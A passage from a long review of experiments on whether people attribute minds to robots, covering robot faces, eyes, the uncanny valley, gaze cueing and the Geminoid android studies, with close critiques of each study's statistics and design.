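The comparison therefore depends entirely on the two robots. A larger response to the machinelike robot than to the humanoid one would fit the socialness order better, and a smaller response would fit the human likeness order better. The response to the machinelike robot was numerically larger in the selected regions, but the difference was not significant in direct tests. A search of the whole brain found one area that responded more to the machinelike robot, the nucleus accumbens, which neuroscientists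 usually associate with reward. That fits the ratings, since participants found the machinelike robot more fun to play against (p = 0.006) and slightly more competitive (p = 0.049). They did not rate it significantly higher for sympathy.

Fun and competitiveness are also poor evidence of mind attribution. A pinball machine is fun, but most players don't believe it thinks. Intelligence ratings, which come closer to measuring agency, followed the order of human likeness instead.

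The robots' behavior in the videos may explain the difference in fun. When the machinelike robot lost, it pouted, slammed its forklift on the table and drove around in circles. The humanoid robot lowered its arms and shook its head, much as the human player did. So lively behavior may make up for an unhumanlike body, at least in how much people enjoy a robot's company. A fair test would have both robots throw the same tantrum, or have one robot lose gracefully in some games and badly in others.

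Whether people's ratings of an opponent match their brain responses to it may also depend on age. *Robots as mirrors of the self*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at Bangor University, describes the same game with 18 children and 18 adults. In the adults, ratings and activity in mentalizing regions both increased with the opponent's socialness. The children's brain activity increased in the same way, but their ratings did not differ among the four opponents. Perhaps the children rated every opponent generously, or perhaps the brain activity reflected something other than an opinion about minds, such as excitement.

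### A robot without a human shape that people rated more humanlike

In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Crowell and colleagues (2019) found ratings that went against the expected order. They showed 99 American undergraduates a video of about three and a half minutes in which a robot demonstrated its abilities and chatted with a student about college football. Half saw NAO, the small humanoid from the puzzle experiment in the previous section. The others saw PeopleBot, a five-foot machine with cameras, speakers and a pair of grippers. Both robots followed the same script and spoke in the same voice.

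Participants ranked 14 adjectives by how well they applied to the robot. Seven described humanlike traits, such as thoughtful, sympathetic, creative and jealous, and seven described behavior, such as agile, energetic and muscular. The humanlike adjectives ranked higher for PeopleBot than for NAO (F = 5.78, p = 0.02), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

In a ranking, an adjective can only move up if another moves down. If NAO's body made "agile" and "energetic" seem especially apt, "thoughtful" had to fall, even if participants found NAO just as thoughtful as PeopleBot. The tests of the two groups of adjectives gave almost identical results (F = 5.78 and 5.76), as expected when raising one group's ranks lowers the other's. The grouping is also odd for a study of minds, since it counts "fearful" as behavior, although fear is a standard example of experience.

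A separate checklist avoided this problem by letting participants mark each adjective true or false. Crowell and colleagues write in their discussion that the checklist also favored the non-humanoid robot, but their analysis showed no significant effect of appearance on the checklist's humanlike adjectives. On another questionnaire, participants rated NAO more expressive than PeopleBot (p = 0.03). The surprising result therefore comes from a single ranking among several measures and could be due to chance.

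If the effect is real, NAO's size may explain it. Crowell and colleagues suggest that the robot, less than two feet tall, seemed like a toy. They had tried to prevent this by standing it on a table so that both robots' heads were at the same height on screen, and each participant saw only one robot. But participants rated NAO as more useful, which seems at odds with seeing it as a toy. BARTHOC Jr. also resembled a small child, and people still found it more intelligent than the Lego arms.

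A more likely reason for the conflict with Krach and colleagues is that the two experiments used different kinds of non-humanoid robot. The Lego arms could only press keys, whereas PeopleBot talked about football as fluently as NAO did. When both robots can hold a conversation, a head and two legs may add little. The machinelike robot in the rock-paper-scissors game fits this explanation, because it also behaved expressively without a human shape. Another difference is that the students in the video study only watched, while the men in the scanner had to outguess their opponents.

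Before the video, Crowell and colleagues also told some participants that the robot was autonomous and others that a person in another room was controlling it. Those told that a person controlled it attributed more humanlike social traits to the robot, both pleasant and unpleasant (F = 5.30, p = 0.02). The researchers had expected the reverse, and they suggest that participants were describing the person they thought was controlling it. The same could happen in Wizard of Oz experiments, where a participant who suspects a hidden operator may call the robot friendly or rude but mean the operator.

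## Faces from machinelike to human, with matching and mismatched behavior

NAO and PeopleBot, the two robots in the football video, differ in height, shape and limbs, so it is hard to tell which of these led people to rate them differently. A researcher who changes only a robot's face, or only the face in a picture, can be much surer of the cause. But a picture shows no behavior, so people can rate it only on its looks.

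### A robot's face that turns into a person's

Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, used image-blending software to make a series of 21 pictures. In steps of 10 percent, they turned EDDIE, a Technical University of Munich robot head with exposed wiring, into Meka Robotics' S2, a humanoid head with an oval shell, and then turned the S2 into a photograph of a human face.

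A group of 160 online workers, paid 20 cents each, rated every picture from 1 to 7 on five questions. They judged whether the face looked alive, whether it looked as though it had a mind, whether its owner would feel pain after falling on hard ground, whether its owner would like to hang out with friends, and whether its owner would be an interesting conversationalist.

Average ratings hardly moved between EDDIE and the S2, even though the S2 looks far more like a person. They rose steeply once the human photograph was part of the mixture. Martini and colleagues described the pattern with two straight lines:

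rating = a + b·x, if x is below d

rating = e + c·x, if x is d or above

Here x is the picture number, from 1 (EDDIE) through 11 (the S2) to 21 (the human face), and d is the breakpoint where the first line ends and the second begins. For pain, the slope was 0.05 before the breakpoint (b) and 0.59 after it (c), so each step after the breakpoint added about twelve times as much to the rating as each step before it.

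A second group of 158 people saw 11 of the pictures and answered 39 questions about each. The researchers grouped the questions into eight kinds of mental state. Each person received 50 cents and gave 429 ratings in an average of 44 minutes, or about six seconds per rating. The two-line pattern appeared again, with the breakpoint at pictures that were about half human.

Martini and colleagues propose that people judge in two steps. They first decide whether a thing could have a mind, and extra human features make little difference until they decide that it could. They then consider particular states such as pain or humor, and each further human feature raises their ratings.

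The evidence for a sharp break comes almost entirely from the second experiment. The researchers compared models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and statisticians usually treat a gap of less than 2 as a tie. In the first experiment, a model of two lines with a breakpoint scored 73.77 and a smooth quadratic curve scored 74.14, which is a tie. In the second, the two-line model was clearly better, scoring 74.33 against 142.01. The breakpoint also moved from about 25 percent human in the first experiment to about 50 percent in the second, but a fixed threshold in people's minds should not move. The researchers suggest that the more specific questions made people stricter, or that people had fewer pictures to compare.

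### Did pain need a more human face?

Martini and colleagues concluded that the breakpoint was the same whichever mental state people judged, but their figures for the first experiment don't fit that conclusion well. The table shows each breakpoint as a percentage of the way from the S2 to the human face.

| Question | Where ratings began to climb | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Looks alive | 9% human | 0 to 18% |
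| Interesting conversationalist | 18% | 9 to 26% |
| Has a mind | 18% | 10 to 27% |
| Hangs out with friends | 28% | 19 to 36% |
| Feels pain | 37% | 30 to 45% |

The interval for pain does not overlap with the intervals for looking alive, conversing or having a mind, which normally indicates a real difference. It does overlap with the interval for hanging out with friends, and the researchers seem to have treated overlap with any neighboring state as a sign of no difference. By these figures, a face had to be more than a third human before people became more inclined to think that a fall would hurt its owner. The second experiment did not confirm this, as its breakpoints for all eight kinds of state, including emotions, fell between 49 and 54 percent.

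The slopes after the breakpoint did differ. In the second experiment, ratings of emotions rose fastest (1.89 points per picture) and ratings of cognitive skills slowest (1.39). Much of this difference comes from the starting points, since people already gave EDDIE about 2.8 for cognitive skills but only 1.7 for emotions. If the two lines meet at the breakpoint, both ratings reach about 6.7 for the human face, so emotions had further to rise. The gap at the start is more informative, because it shows that people found it easier to believe that a bare machine can think than that it can feel.

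The bend may come from how the row of pictures was constructed, as the researchers acknowledge. They joined two separate series at the S2 rather than blending EDDIE directly with the human face, because those blends would not have looked like any kind of agent.

It is also unclear what people thought they were rating. The last picture is a photograph of a real person, and the pictures just before it are close to that, so high ratings there show only that people think humans have minds. Only the pictures between EDDIE and the S2 plainly show robots, and among those a more humanlike appearance raised ratings by less than half a point.

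*Wall-E vs. Terminator*, a more recent preprint, casts doubt on a common threshold for all mental states. Ratings of both agency and experience rose with robots' human likeness, but experience leveled off at medium human likeness, while agency dipped at around 75 percent. The preprint concludes that a designer who wants a robot to seem able to plan, or to feel, has to choose particular features and can't rely on making it more humanlike overall.

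### Robots with and without eyes

Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster tested one such feature, eyes, in a study in the 2026 volume of *Consciousness and Cognition*. All their pictures showed robots, which avoided the problem of the human photograph. Tampere University's press release, *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (November 2025), reports that people attributed more agency and experience to robots with eyes.

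In the study described in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026), researchers used an AI image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of full-bodied humanoid robots, with two versions of each robot, one with eyes and one with the eyes digitally removed. Some robots had childlike proportions and others adult ones, and some had a humanoid face while others had a display screen instead. In an online experiment, 200 adults from Western, English-speaking countries each saw 24 pictures and answered four questions about each on a scale from 1 to 9, such as whether the robot could feel fear or act with self-control.

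Eyes raised ratings on both dimensions, more so for childlike robots than for adult ones. Robots with a screen for a face scored slightly higher than robots with a humanoid face. Similarly, the rock-paper-scissors players in the scanner enjoyed the less humanlike robot with pixelated eyes more than the humanoid. The researchers suspect that the screen faces scored higher because people associate screens with advanced computers.

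In a second experiment, 100 other adults took an implicit association test, in which people sort pictures and words as fast as they can with two keys. Someone who sorts faster when robots with eyes share a key with words like "emotional" than when eyeless robots do probably associates eyes with emotion. Fifty-one people sorted words about agency, such as "planful" and "mindless", and 49 sorted words about experience, such as "sensitive" and "unfeeling". Both groups associated eyes with having more of a mind.

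Tampere University presents this as a sign that eyes increase mind perception at a preconscious level. But the test measures how strongly people associate two ideas, and they can do so without holding the matching belief. For example, someone may quickly sort owls with words for wisdom and still think owls are fairly stupid.

The eyeless pictures may also have looked wrong to people instead of neutral, since the researchers made them by removing the eyes. Schein and Gray, in *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley*, found that people judged human faces without eyes to be uncanny, partly because they thought such a person lacked feelings. So it may be more accurate to say that missing eyes lower ratings than that eyes raise them. Comparing both versions with a robot designed without a face would help separate these effects.

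### A face on a robot that takes blood pressure

Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Robots with Display Screens*, varied the face of a robot that was in the room with the participant. The robot was a PeopleBot with a speaker, a screen and a blood pressure cuff. Thirty people (average age 22.5) met it three times in random order. Each time it drove up to them, introduced itself, explained how to put on the cuff, read out the result, thanked them and left.

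On one visit the screen showed a humanlike face modeled on a photograph of a male student. On another it showed the same face, but silver and metallic, with blank holes for eyes. On the third it showed only the words "healthcare robot". After each visit, participants rated the robot on three capacities related to agency (thinking, recognizing emotions and communicating) and three related to experience (pleasure, pain and consciousness).

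| Measure | No face | Silver face | Humanlike face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike, 0 to 100 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 49.4 |
| Alive, 0 to 100 | 20.5 | 31.3 | 40.6 |
| Eerie, 0 to 100 | Not asked | 54.5 | 39.7 |
| Sociable, 0 to 6 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 2.57 |
| People who liked it best | 9 | 3 | 18 |

The face affected ratings of both agency (F = 9.34, p < 0.001) and experience (F = 11.20, p < 0.001). Either face got significantly higher ratings than no face, but the humanlike face did not differ significantly from the silver one on agency (p = 0.259) or experience (p = 0.072). Broadbent and colleagues concluded that people attribute more of a mind to a robot with a more humanlike face, which is a broader claim than these comparisons support. The averages differed in the direction the researchers expected, and 30 people may have been too few to confirm the difference.

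The displays also differed in behavior, since both faces moved their lips in time with the speech and could show expressions, while the screen with words did neither. A talking face communicates more than a loudspeaker, and communicating was one of the three items for agency. The researchers also encouraged comparison by telling participants that the study was about which robot people preferred.

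Trust ratings did not follow the same pattern as the mind ratings. The robot scored close to the maximum for trustworthiness with all three screens, and the version with no face had the highest average. One participant called the faceless version "more honest" in some ways, because it was clear that there was no person inside. The researchers had expected blood pressure to rise if the silver face made people uneasy, but it did not differ between the screens either.

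This experiment comes closer than the others to the situation Harnad's argument is about. The robot was physically present and did the same job with the same words each time, yet participants credited it with more of a mind when it had a face. The face affected their ratings even though they had good reason to know it was a picture on a screen.

### The uncanny valley and the capacity to feel

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots better as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and become unnerving. Mori called this dip in liking the uncanny valley.

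Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, two of the psychologists behind the survey that found agency and experience, proposed in *Feeling robots and human zombies* that humanlike robots disturb people because their appearance suggests a capacity to feel, which people don't expect machines to have. They recruited 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed them 12 seconds of video of a lifelike robot called Kaspar. Some saw its humanlike face, and others saw it from behind, with only wiring and electrical parts visible. Participants then rated their unease and the robot's capacities from 1 to 5.

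| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Filmed from behind | Filmed from the front | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unease | 1.32 | 1.77 | p < 0.01 |
| Experience (pain, fear) | 1.30 | 1.71 | p < 0.01 |
| Agency (planning, self-control) | 2.00 | 1.87 | Not significant |

In Gray and Wegner's study, people who saw the robot's face credited the robot with more feeling but not with more ability to plan. People who credited it with more feeling were also more uneasy, but perceived ability to plan did not predict unease. A test of whether perceived feeling accounted for part of the link between seeing the face and unease was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

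All these ratings were low. The bottom of the scale meant "not at all", and the average for experience stayed below 2 even with the face in view. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, since people who find a robot creepy might then be readier to suppose that it has some kind of mind. Filming the robot from behind made it look mechanical, but Broadbent and colleagues point out that the viewpoint itself could also have changed people's impressions.

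Gray and Wegner tested for causation in two further experiments by telling people what a computer or a person could feel or do. One experiment described a supercomputer to 45 people as an ordinary but powerful machine, as able to plan and control itself, or as able to feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. The other showed 44 people a picture of a man described as normal, unable to plan, or unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear.

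| Average unease, 1 to 5 | Normal | Different agency | Different experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | 1.22 | 1.36 (can plan) | 3.27 (can feel) |
| Man | 1.88 | 1.98 (can't plan) | 2.88 (can't feel) |

People found both a computer that feels and a man who doesn't unsettling, while changes in agency made almost no difference. The effect of the feeling computer, about two points, is much larger than that of Kaspar's face. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues found the same order in online experiments with written descriptions of a new generation of robots. Robots that could feel were the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan and then robots without a mind. Yam et al. (2021) argue more generally that robots unnerve people when they seem capable of humanlike emotions, whether because of their looks, their actions or a description.

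### Eeriness without a mind behind it

The experiments with descriptions are good evidence that people dislike the idea of a machine with feelings, but they don't show that this dislike is why a lifelike face looks eerie. The face could disturb people for a separate reason, before they form any view about what the robot feels.

The results of Broadbent and colleagues suggest that a robot's face can be eerier without making the robot seem more capable of experience. The silver face was eerier than the humanlike one, yet the humanlike face had the higher average for experience, the opposite of what Gray and Wegner would predict. Within each version, eeriness did not correlate significantly with perceived experience (−0.004 for the silver face and −0.21 for the humanlike one) or with agency. With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the study could have missed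 a modest link, but neither correlation with experience was in the predicted direction. People who found the humanlike robot eerier also found it less sociable, less amiable and less trustworthy, with correlations slightly stronger than −0.5.

The teams' different questions and methods may explain part of the conflict. One team showed strangers a 12-second video and asked about pain and fear. The other asked about pain, pleasure and consciousness, and had people compare three versions of a robot that had just taken their blood pressure.

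Wang et al. (2020) note that most accounts of the eeriness focus on how people perceive the replica's physical properties, such as humanlike eyes next to a doll-like nose. They also discuss a rival account, the dehumanization hypothesis, in which people first see a replica as human but stop doing so when they notice its mechanical traits. On this view, people feel uneasy because they stop attributing a mind to the replica, whereas Gray and Wegner attribute the unease to seeing a mind in it.

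Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested predictions from nine classes of theory on 136 people, who rated ten classes of images for eeriness and coldness. They found support for an account based on configural processing, which means perceiving a face or other familiar object through the arrangement of its parts. People easily notice when an eye sits slightly too high, and such errors stand out more the closer a figure comes to something they know well. Diel and MacDorman also cite evidence that figures modeled on animals can seem eerie. This doesn't fit well with the idea that machines are unsettling because they seem to feel, since people readily accept that a cat feels things. Gray and Wegner themselves acknowledged that monkeys show something like the uncanny valley, so perceived minds can't be the whole explanation.

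The existence of the uncanny valley effect is better established than its cause. Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman (2022) combined 72 of 468 candidate studies in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*. They confirmed that the effect is statistically significant but found no consensus on the theory behind it or how to study it.

It is safest to treat eeriness, like liking, as a separate outcome from mind perception. A participant who calls an android creepy may have sensed a mind in it, or may only have noticed something wrong with its mouth.

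### A face whose glance is a good or a bad clue

None of the face experiments described so far varied what the robot did. Abubshait and Wiese (2017), in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, varied both looks and behavior in a standard laboratory task called gaze cueing. A face appears in the middle of a screen, looking straight ahead. After about a second, its eyes turn left or right. Half a second later, a letter, F or T, appears on one side, and the participant presses a key to identify it.

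People usually respond faster when the letter appears where the face is looking. The gaze-cueing effect is the average response time when the letter appears on the opposite side, minus the average when it appears on the side the face is looking toward. If those averages were 520 and 500 milliseconds, the effect would be 20 milliseconds. A larger effect means the participant followed the gaze more strongly.

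The researchers blended the S2 head with a photograph of a man to make two faces, one 80 percent human and the other 20 percent. They also made the gaze either reliable, pointing to the letter's side in 80 percent of trials, or random, pointing there in 50 percent. The human-looking face with reliable gaze and the robot-looking face with random gaze are congruent pairings, because looks and behavior both suggest a mind in the first and the lack of one in the second. The other two pairings, a human-looking face with random gaze and a robot-looking face with reliable gaze, are incongruent.

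Each participant did 160 trials with each face. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a group in which both faces' gaze was reliable or one in which it was random. Before and after each block, participants rated from 1 to 8 whether they thought the agent had a mind. The researchers recruited 86 students and excluded 23 whose accuracy was below 90 percent, which left 32 in the reliable group and 31 in the random group.

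| Outcome | Human-looking against robot-looking face | Reliable against random gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze-cueing effect | No significant difference (p = 0.67) | 26.4 against 15.4 milliseconds (p = 0.024) |
| Mind rating before the task | 6.18 against 3.14 (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.12) |
| Mind rating after the task | 5.29 against 3.63 (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.28) |

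The face's looks changed how people rated its mind, and its behavior changed how strongly they followed its gaze. Neither factor had a significant effect on the other outcome. Mismatched looks and behavior had no significant additional effect on either outcome. Reliability affected gaze following about equally for both faces (p = 0.89), and the interaction between looks and behavior in the mind ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.06 both before and after).

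### Which matters more depends on the measure

Taken alone, the ratings from this experiment suggest that appearance matters and behavior doesn't, but the response times alone suggest the reverse. Three points on a scale can't be compared with 11 milliseconds, so we can't tell from this experiment which factor matters more overall.

Abubshait and Wiese suggest that people rely on behavior when they work with a robot and on looks when they judge its lasting traits from outside. That is possible, but other experiments don't fit this division. In the ball game of Thellman and colleagues, a robot's demonstration of reasoning changed what people said about its mind but not how they acted in the game, which is the opposite pattern. In the online Tower of Hanoi experiment, social behavior raised mind ratings by more than half a point. These studies differ greatly in what they count as behavior.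 A robot that reasons aloud or says it enjoys playing gives people much more to consider when they rate its mind than a pair of eyes that moves left or right.

The design also made looks more likely than gaze to affect the ratings. Every student saw both faces and could compare them, but each saw only reliable or only random gaze, and the researchers never told anyone how reliable the cues were. People notice contrasts more easily than absolute levels, so gaze reliability might well affect ratings if each person met both a reliable and an unreliable gazer.

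In any case, the response times are doubtful evidence about whether people see a mind in a face. A cue that is right four times out of five is worth following whatever its source, and people would probably learn to follow an equally reliable arrow. Students in the random group still responded about 15 milliseconds faster on the side the eyes pointed to, though the eyes gave no useful information, which shows how little a mind need be involved. If gaze following indicated mind attribution, it would be stronger for a face that people believe has a mind when the cue is equally informative. The human-looking face received mind ratings twice as high as the robot's, but people followed its gaze no more.

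Abubshait and Wiese are also cautious about the ratings. They call them mind judgments because they think participants were mostly judging how much the face resembled beings that have minds. If so, the way the faces were made almost guarantees the large effect of appearance, since a picture that is 80 percent human resembles a human more than one that is 20 percent human.

### What changed after 160 trials

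Over 160 trials of the task, or roughly nine minutes, the human-looking face's average rating fell by about a point and the robot-looking face's rose by about half a point. This cut the human-looking face's lead from 3.04 points to 1.66. Reliable gaze made no difference to the change.

Abubshait and Wiese suggest that the human-looking face disappointed people because its eyes jumped instead of moving as living eyes do, while the robot surprised them by giving social signals at all. They considered whether asking the same question twice could explain the shift, but thought this unlikely because the two ratings moved in opposite directions. But both ratings moved toward the middle of the scale, which would also happen if people became less sure of an extreme first answer or felt that a repeated question called for a different answer.

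If the change is real, it supports the guess that looks count most when people have little else to go on. Most of the experiments on faces gave people very little else. In the second blending experiment, raters saw still pictures and spent about six seconds on each answer, and Kaspar was on screen for 12 seconds. The robots with and without eyes never moved, and Linnunsalo told Dolan that the team can't yet say how far its findings extend to robots that move or speak. Even the face in the gaze task was two still pictures shown one after the other. Only the blood pressure robot acted in front of people, and it followed the same short script each time.

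The most humanlike pictures have another weakness. A participant may mistake a face that is 80 percent human for a man in a slightly odd photograph, and would then be rating a man when giving a 6 out of 8. The question "Do you think this agent has a mind?" would not correct the mistake. The experiments in which people could see that they were judging a robot avoid this problem, but the effects they found came from adding a face to a screen or a pair of eyes to a head, and neither change makes a robot look close to human.

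A better test would compare an android, which has a fully human face, with a plainer robot. People would know that the android is a machine, and both robots would behave well or badly. Some researchers have had access to an android.

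## Androids built to look like people

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, and his colleagues built androids partly because of a problem with using ordinary robots in experiments. When people respond differently to a mechanical-looking robot than to a person, researchers can't tell whether the cause is its looks, its movements or both. *Geminoid Studies* (Ishiguro and Dalla Libera, 2018) collects the group's attempts to get around this problem with androids whose bodies copy a real person's. With an android that looks nearly human, an experimenter can vary how it moves and see what difference that makes.

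The group made the android Repliee Q2 by taking molds of a living person with dental foam, restoring the skin texture that molding had blurred, and casting a silicone skin. Under the skin, 42 actuators driven by compressed air move the upper body, 13 of them in the head. Air keeps the movements quiet and lets an arm give way when someone pushes it, but it requires a large compressor, so the android can't walk. A later android, Geminoid HI-1, copies Ishiguro himself. It has 50 actuators, stays seated, and can speak with the voice of a remote operator, because the group judged that the artificial intelligence of the time could not keep up a long conversation.

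### Two seconds behind a curtain

In *Composition and Evaluation of the Humanlike Motions of an Android*, Noma, Saiwaki and colleagues (2006) briefly showed people either an android or a person, then asked whether they had seen a human. Scientific American's *Android Science* very probably describes the same experiment. The experimenters asked people to name the color of a cloth behind a curtain, then drew the curtain back for two seconds. The android Repliee was behind it too, either motionless or making the small movements that people make without noticing.

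A chapter that Ishiguro co-wrote in *Geminoid Studies* reports that 77 percent of people recognized the motionless android as a robot, whereas Scientific American gives 70 percent. According to the chapter, 70 percent could not tell the android from a human when it made small movements like breathing and blinking. By either account, these movements at least doubled the share of people the android fooled.

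The cloth made this a better test than asking people to spot a robot, because they had no reason to look for one. It also gave them something else to look at. The percentages would be easier to interpret if the chapter also gave the share of people who mistook the real person for a robot. If a tenth of viewers made that mistake, for instance, some of those who spotted the android would have been guessing.

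Noma and colleagues call their procedure a "total Turing test", but it has little in common with Harnad's test of the same name. Repliee only had to breathe and blink for two seconds, far short of the full range of human abilities that Harnad's test requires. The procedure is no closer to Turing's game, because the judge had almost nothing to go on except looks. Commenting on the comparison in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus, Ishiguro said that the original Turing test is based only on text.

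Another team in the group, led by Takenobu Chikaraishi, tried to make Repliee Q2's movements depend on the people around it. They watched two volunteers sit and wait while another person moved about nearby, then asked the volunteers how they had felt. The volunteers found it unpleasant when the person stood in front of them and stared, but didn't much mind when the person walked around without staring. The researchers sorted these feelings into five moods, including fear and acceptance, and used floor sensors and cameras to detect where a visitor stood and how the visitor behaved. They programmed the android to glance and move in ways that suited the matching mood.

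The team expected people to attribute mental states to an android that reacted this way. They compared it with one that moved at random and concluded that the sensors made the interaction relatively humanlike. But Repliee's "mood" was only a label for a combination of position and behavior, and judging an android's manner humanlike is different from thinking it feels afraid.

### An unannounced visitor in a café

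In August 2009, Geminoid HI-1 sat for three weeks at a table in a café in Linz, Austria, with a laptop in front of it and travel brochures about Japan beside it. No sign told visitors that they might meet a robot. Astrid von der Pütten and colleagues, whose report is also in the collection, filmed what happened with five cameras and interviewed visitors on their way to the bar. They ran the android in three modes. In the first, it blinked and breathed but kept looking at the laptop. In the second, face-tracking software made it look up at anyone who faced it. In the third, a hidden experimenter directed its gaze and spoke through it, offering passersby a brochure.

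Without mentioning robots, the interviewer asked visitors whether they had noticed the information table and, if not, whether anything unusual had caught their attention. Of the 98 people who agreed to let the researchers film them, 91 had passed the android and seven had passed Ishiguro himself, who sometimes sat at the same table.

Of the 91, 23 said nothing related to the robot, 18 had taken it for a human, and 50 said they had seen a robot. But 18 of those 50 added that they had at first taken it for a person. So 36 of the 68 people who clearly noticed the android, just over half, thought it was human at least for a moment. Most of the 18 who still thought so at the interview refused to believe the interviewer when she told them it was a robot.

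The 23 who said nothing are harder to interpret. Some may have seen a man at a laptop and not thought him worth mentioning, and others may not have looked. Two of the seven people who passed the real Ishiguro also reported nothing special, so going unnoticed in a café is weak evidence that an android looks human.

Visitors who recognized the robot most often mentioned its stiff posture and abrupt movements (21 people) or its unnatural hands (14). Five thought the face looked like a mask, and two had noticed something like cables. A few weren't sure what it was and settled on a wax figure, a disabled person or an "extraterrestrial". Only three people mentioned any unease. When the android was exhibited at an arts festival in the same building, other researchers asked 24 visitors directly about their feelings, and 37.5 percent reported something uncanny, strange or weird. The direct question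 may explain much of the difference.

How visitors behaved depended on what the android did.

| Android's mode | Visitors | Average attention to the android | Average time close to it | Visitors who spoke to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked only at the laptop | 30 | 4.1 seconds | 5.1 seconds | 0 |
| Looked up at people | 45 | 22.7 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 5 |
| Looked up and spoke, through an operator | 16 | 48.6 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 7 |

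Both time measures differed significantly across the modes, although the difference in attention between the first two modes fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). In the other two modes, visitors waved at the android, pulled faces at it and photographed it to see whether it would react, and one woman stuck out her tongue. Nobody did any of these things when it looked only at the laptop. Still, 12 of the 50 people who had recognized a robot said that getting a coffee or something to eat was more important.

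The more the android looked at people, the more likely they were to realize that it was a robot. Movement had helped an android pass as human in the curtain experiment, but those movements, such as breathing and blinking, were slight. Geminoid HI-1 had to raise its head to look at someone, a large movement that it made jerkily, and visitors had longer to study it. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect of eye contact disappeared once they accounted for how long people stayed near the android. Each extra second close to it multiplied the odds of recognizing a robot by 1.07, so ten extra seconds roughly doubled them.

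The researchers interpreted this to mean that eye contact kept people near the android long enough to realize it was a machine. But people could instead have stayed because they had just realized that the man at the table was a machine. The researchers also did not randomly assign visitors to the modes. The operator's mode had the fewest participants, because fewer people agreed to take part on the days when it ran.

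### A human face that moves like a machine

Several visitors, then, recognized the android by a mismatch between human looks and mechanical movement. In a 2012 fMRI study, *The thing that should not be*, Ayse Saygin, Ishiguro and colleagues looked for an effect of that mismatch in the brain. Participants watched films of the same actions performed by a person, by Repliee Q2, and by Repliee Q2 with its skin removed to show the machinery. The android moved mechanically in both versions, so only the version with skin combined human looks with mechanical movement.

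Saygin and colleagues used repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when it processes the same thing twice in a row. At the second showing, the response dropped by about the same amount for the person and the exposed machine, but by more for the android. The difference was clearest in the anterior intraparietal sulcus on both sides of the brain, part of a network that responds when people watch others act. Neither looks nor movement alone explained the pattern in most of this network.

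Saygin and colleagues suggested that the pattern might reflect prediction error. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next, and much of its activity represents the difference between the prediction and what arrives. A human body leads the brain to predict smooth human movement, and the exposed machine leads it to predict mechanical movement. Both predictions hold, so the error is small. The android looks human but moves mechanically, so the error is large. At the second showing, the brain has adjusted its prediction, the error shrinks, and the response drops more than it does for the other two figures.

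The explanation fits the data and offers a possible cause for the uncanny valley, but the study did not include a figure with mechanical looks and human movement. If any mismatch between looks and movement produces the error, such a figure should produce it too. If only the android does, something about human looks must also matter.

Prediction error also has no particular connection with minds. A film-set boulder that weighs almost nothing violates the prediction of anyone who lifts it, but doesn't lead them to see a mind in it. Another brain study in the group's collection, by Goh Matsuda and colleagues, also suggests that movement matters. The researchers compared people's brain activity as they watched actions performed by a person and by several robots that varied in how humanlike they were. They concluded that appearance did not crucially affect activity in the brain's mirroring regions,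 and that engineers who want humanlike robots should work on other factors such as motion.

### When visitors began to treat the android as someone

The sociologist Ilona Straub studied the same café and the same three modes, but asked when visitors stopped treating Geminoid HI-1 as an object. In a chapter with Nishio and Ishiguro, she describes the reactions of 30 people in each mode. While the android only idled, visitors examined it closely, discussed it in its presence and touched its silicone skin. When it followed them with its eyes, they greeted it or asked its name. When it didn't answer, they moved their hands and heads to find the limits of its tracking, then went back to discussing its mechanics.

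Visitors behaved differently again when an operator spoke through the android. They kept eye contact, smiled, and asked where it came from and how it worked. They still tested it, but with questions instead of hand movements. Very few touched it, and those who did asked its permission first.

Straub (2016), in *It looks like a human!*, relates the three modes to three social settings. In the first, two parties are merely in the same place; in the second, called co-presence, they are aware of each other; and in the third, they interact. She found that visitors ascribed more agency to the android as its social activity increased. She uses "agency" in the sociological sense of being a party to an interaction. This is close to agency as a dimension of mind, but a visitor could accept the android as a conversation partner without having any view about its plans.

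Asking the android's permission before touching it is a striking change, because it treats the android as having a say over its own body. But a person was answering through the android, so visitors who suspected this may have been asking the operator instead. The same problem arose with the football video, when some viewers heard that a person was controlling the robot. However, an earlier analysis of 30 conversations with the operated android suggests that visitors tended to give it an identity of its own, whoever was operating it. They described it in a mixture of human and robotic terms, as something in between.

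An android can affect people socially even when they pay it little attention. In an orthopedics clinic at Osaka University Hospital, Eri Takano and colleagues placed the android Repliee Q2 behind the doctor, at the edge of patients' vision. When it nodded and smiled in time with the patient, patients formed a better impression of the doctor. An earlier trial with 44 patients produced a similar result with a human bystander, even though most of those patients said they were indifferent to her presence. Patients' opinions of the doctor don't show what mental states, if any, they attributed to the onlooker.

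### Mistaken for a person, or known to be a machine

The curtain test and the café interviews measured whether people took an android for a human being, which is different from whether they see a mind in a robot, although the answers can look alike. A visitor who saw a man typing on a laptop presumably assumed he had thoughts, as anyone would with a stranger in a café. But she thought she was looking at a man, so her judgment shows only that the android looked convincingly human and that she thinks men have minds. We can't tell from it whether she would see a mind in something she knew was a robot.

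People may change such a judgment when they learn that they are dealing with a robot. At the festival, one visitor told interviewers that he had found the conversation amusing until he realized that his partner was a robot, and then felt weird. His feelings changed although the android had done nothing different. If the interviewers had asked him about its mind before and after he realized this, comparing his answers would have shown how much they depended on what he thought it was.

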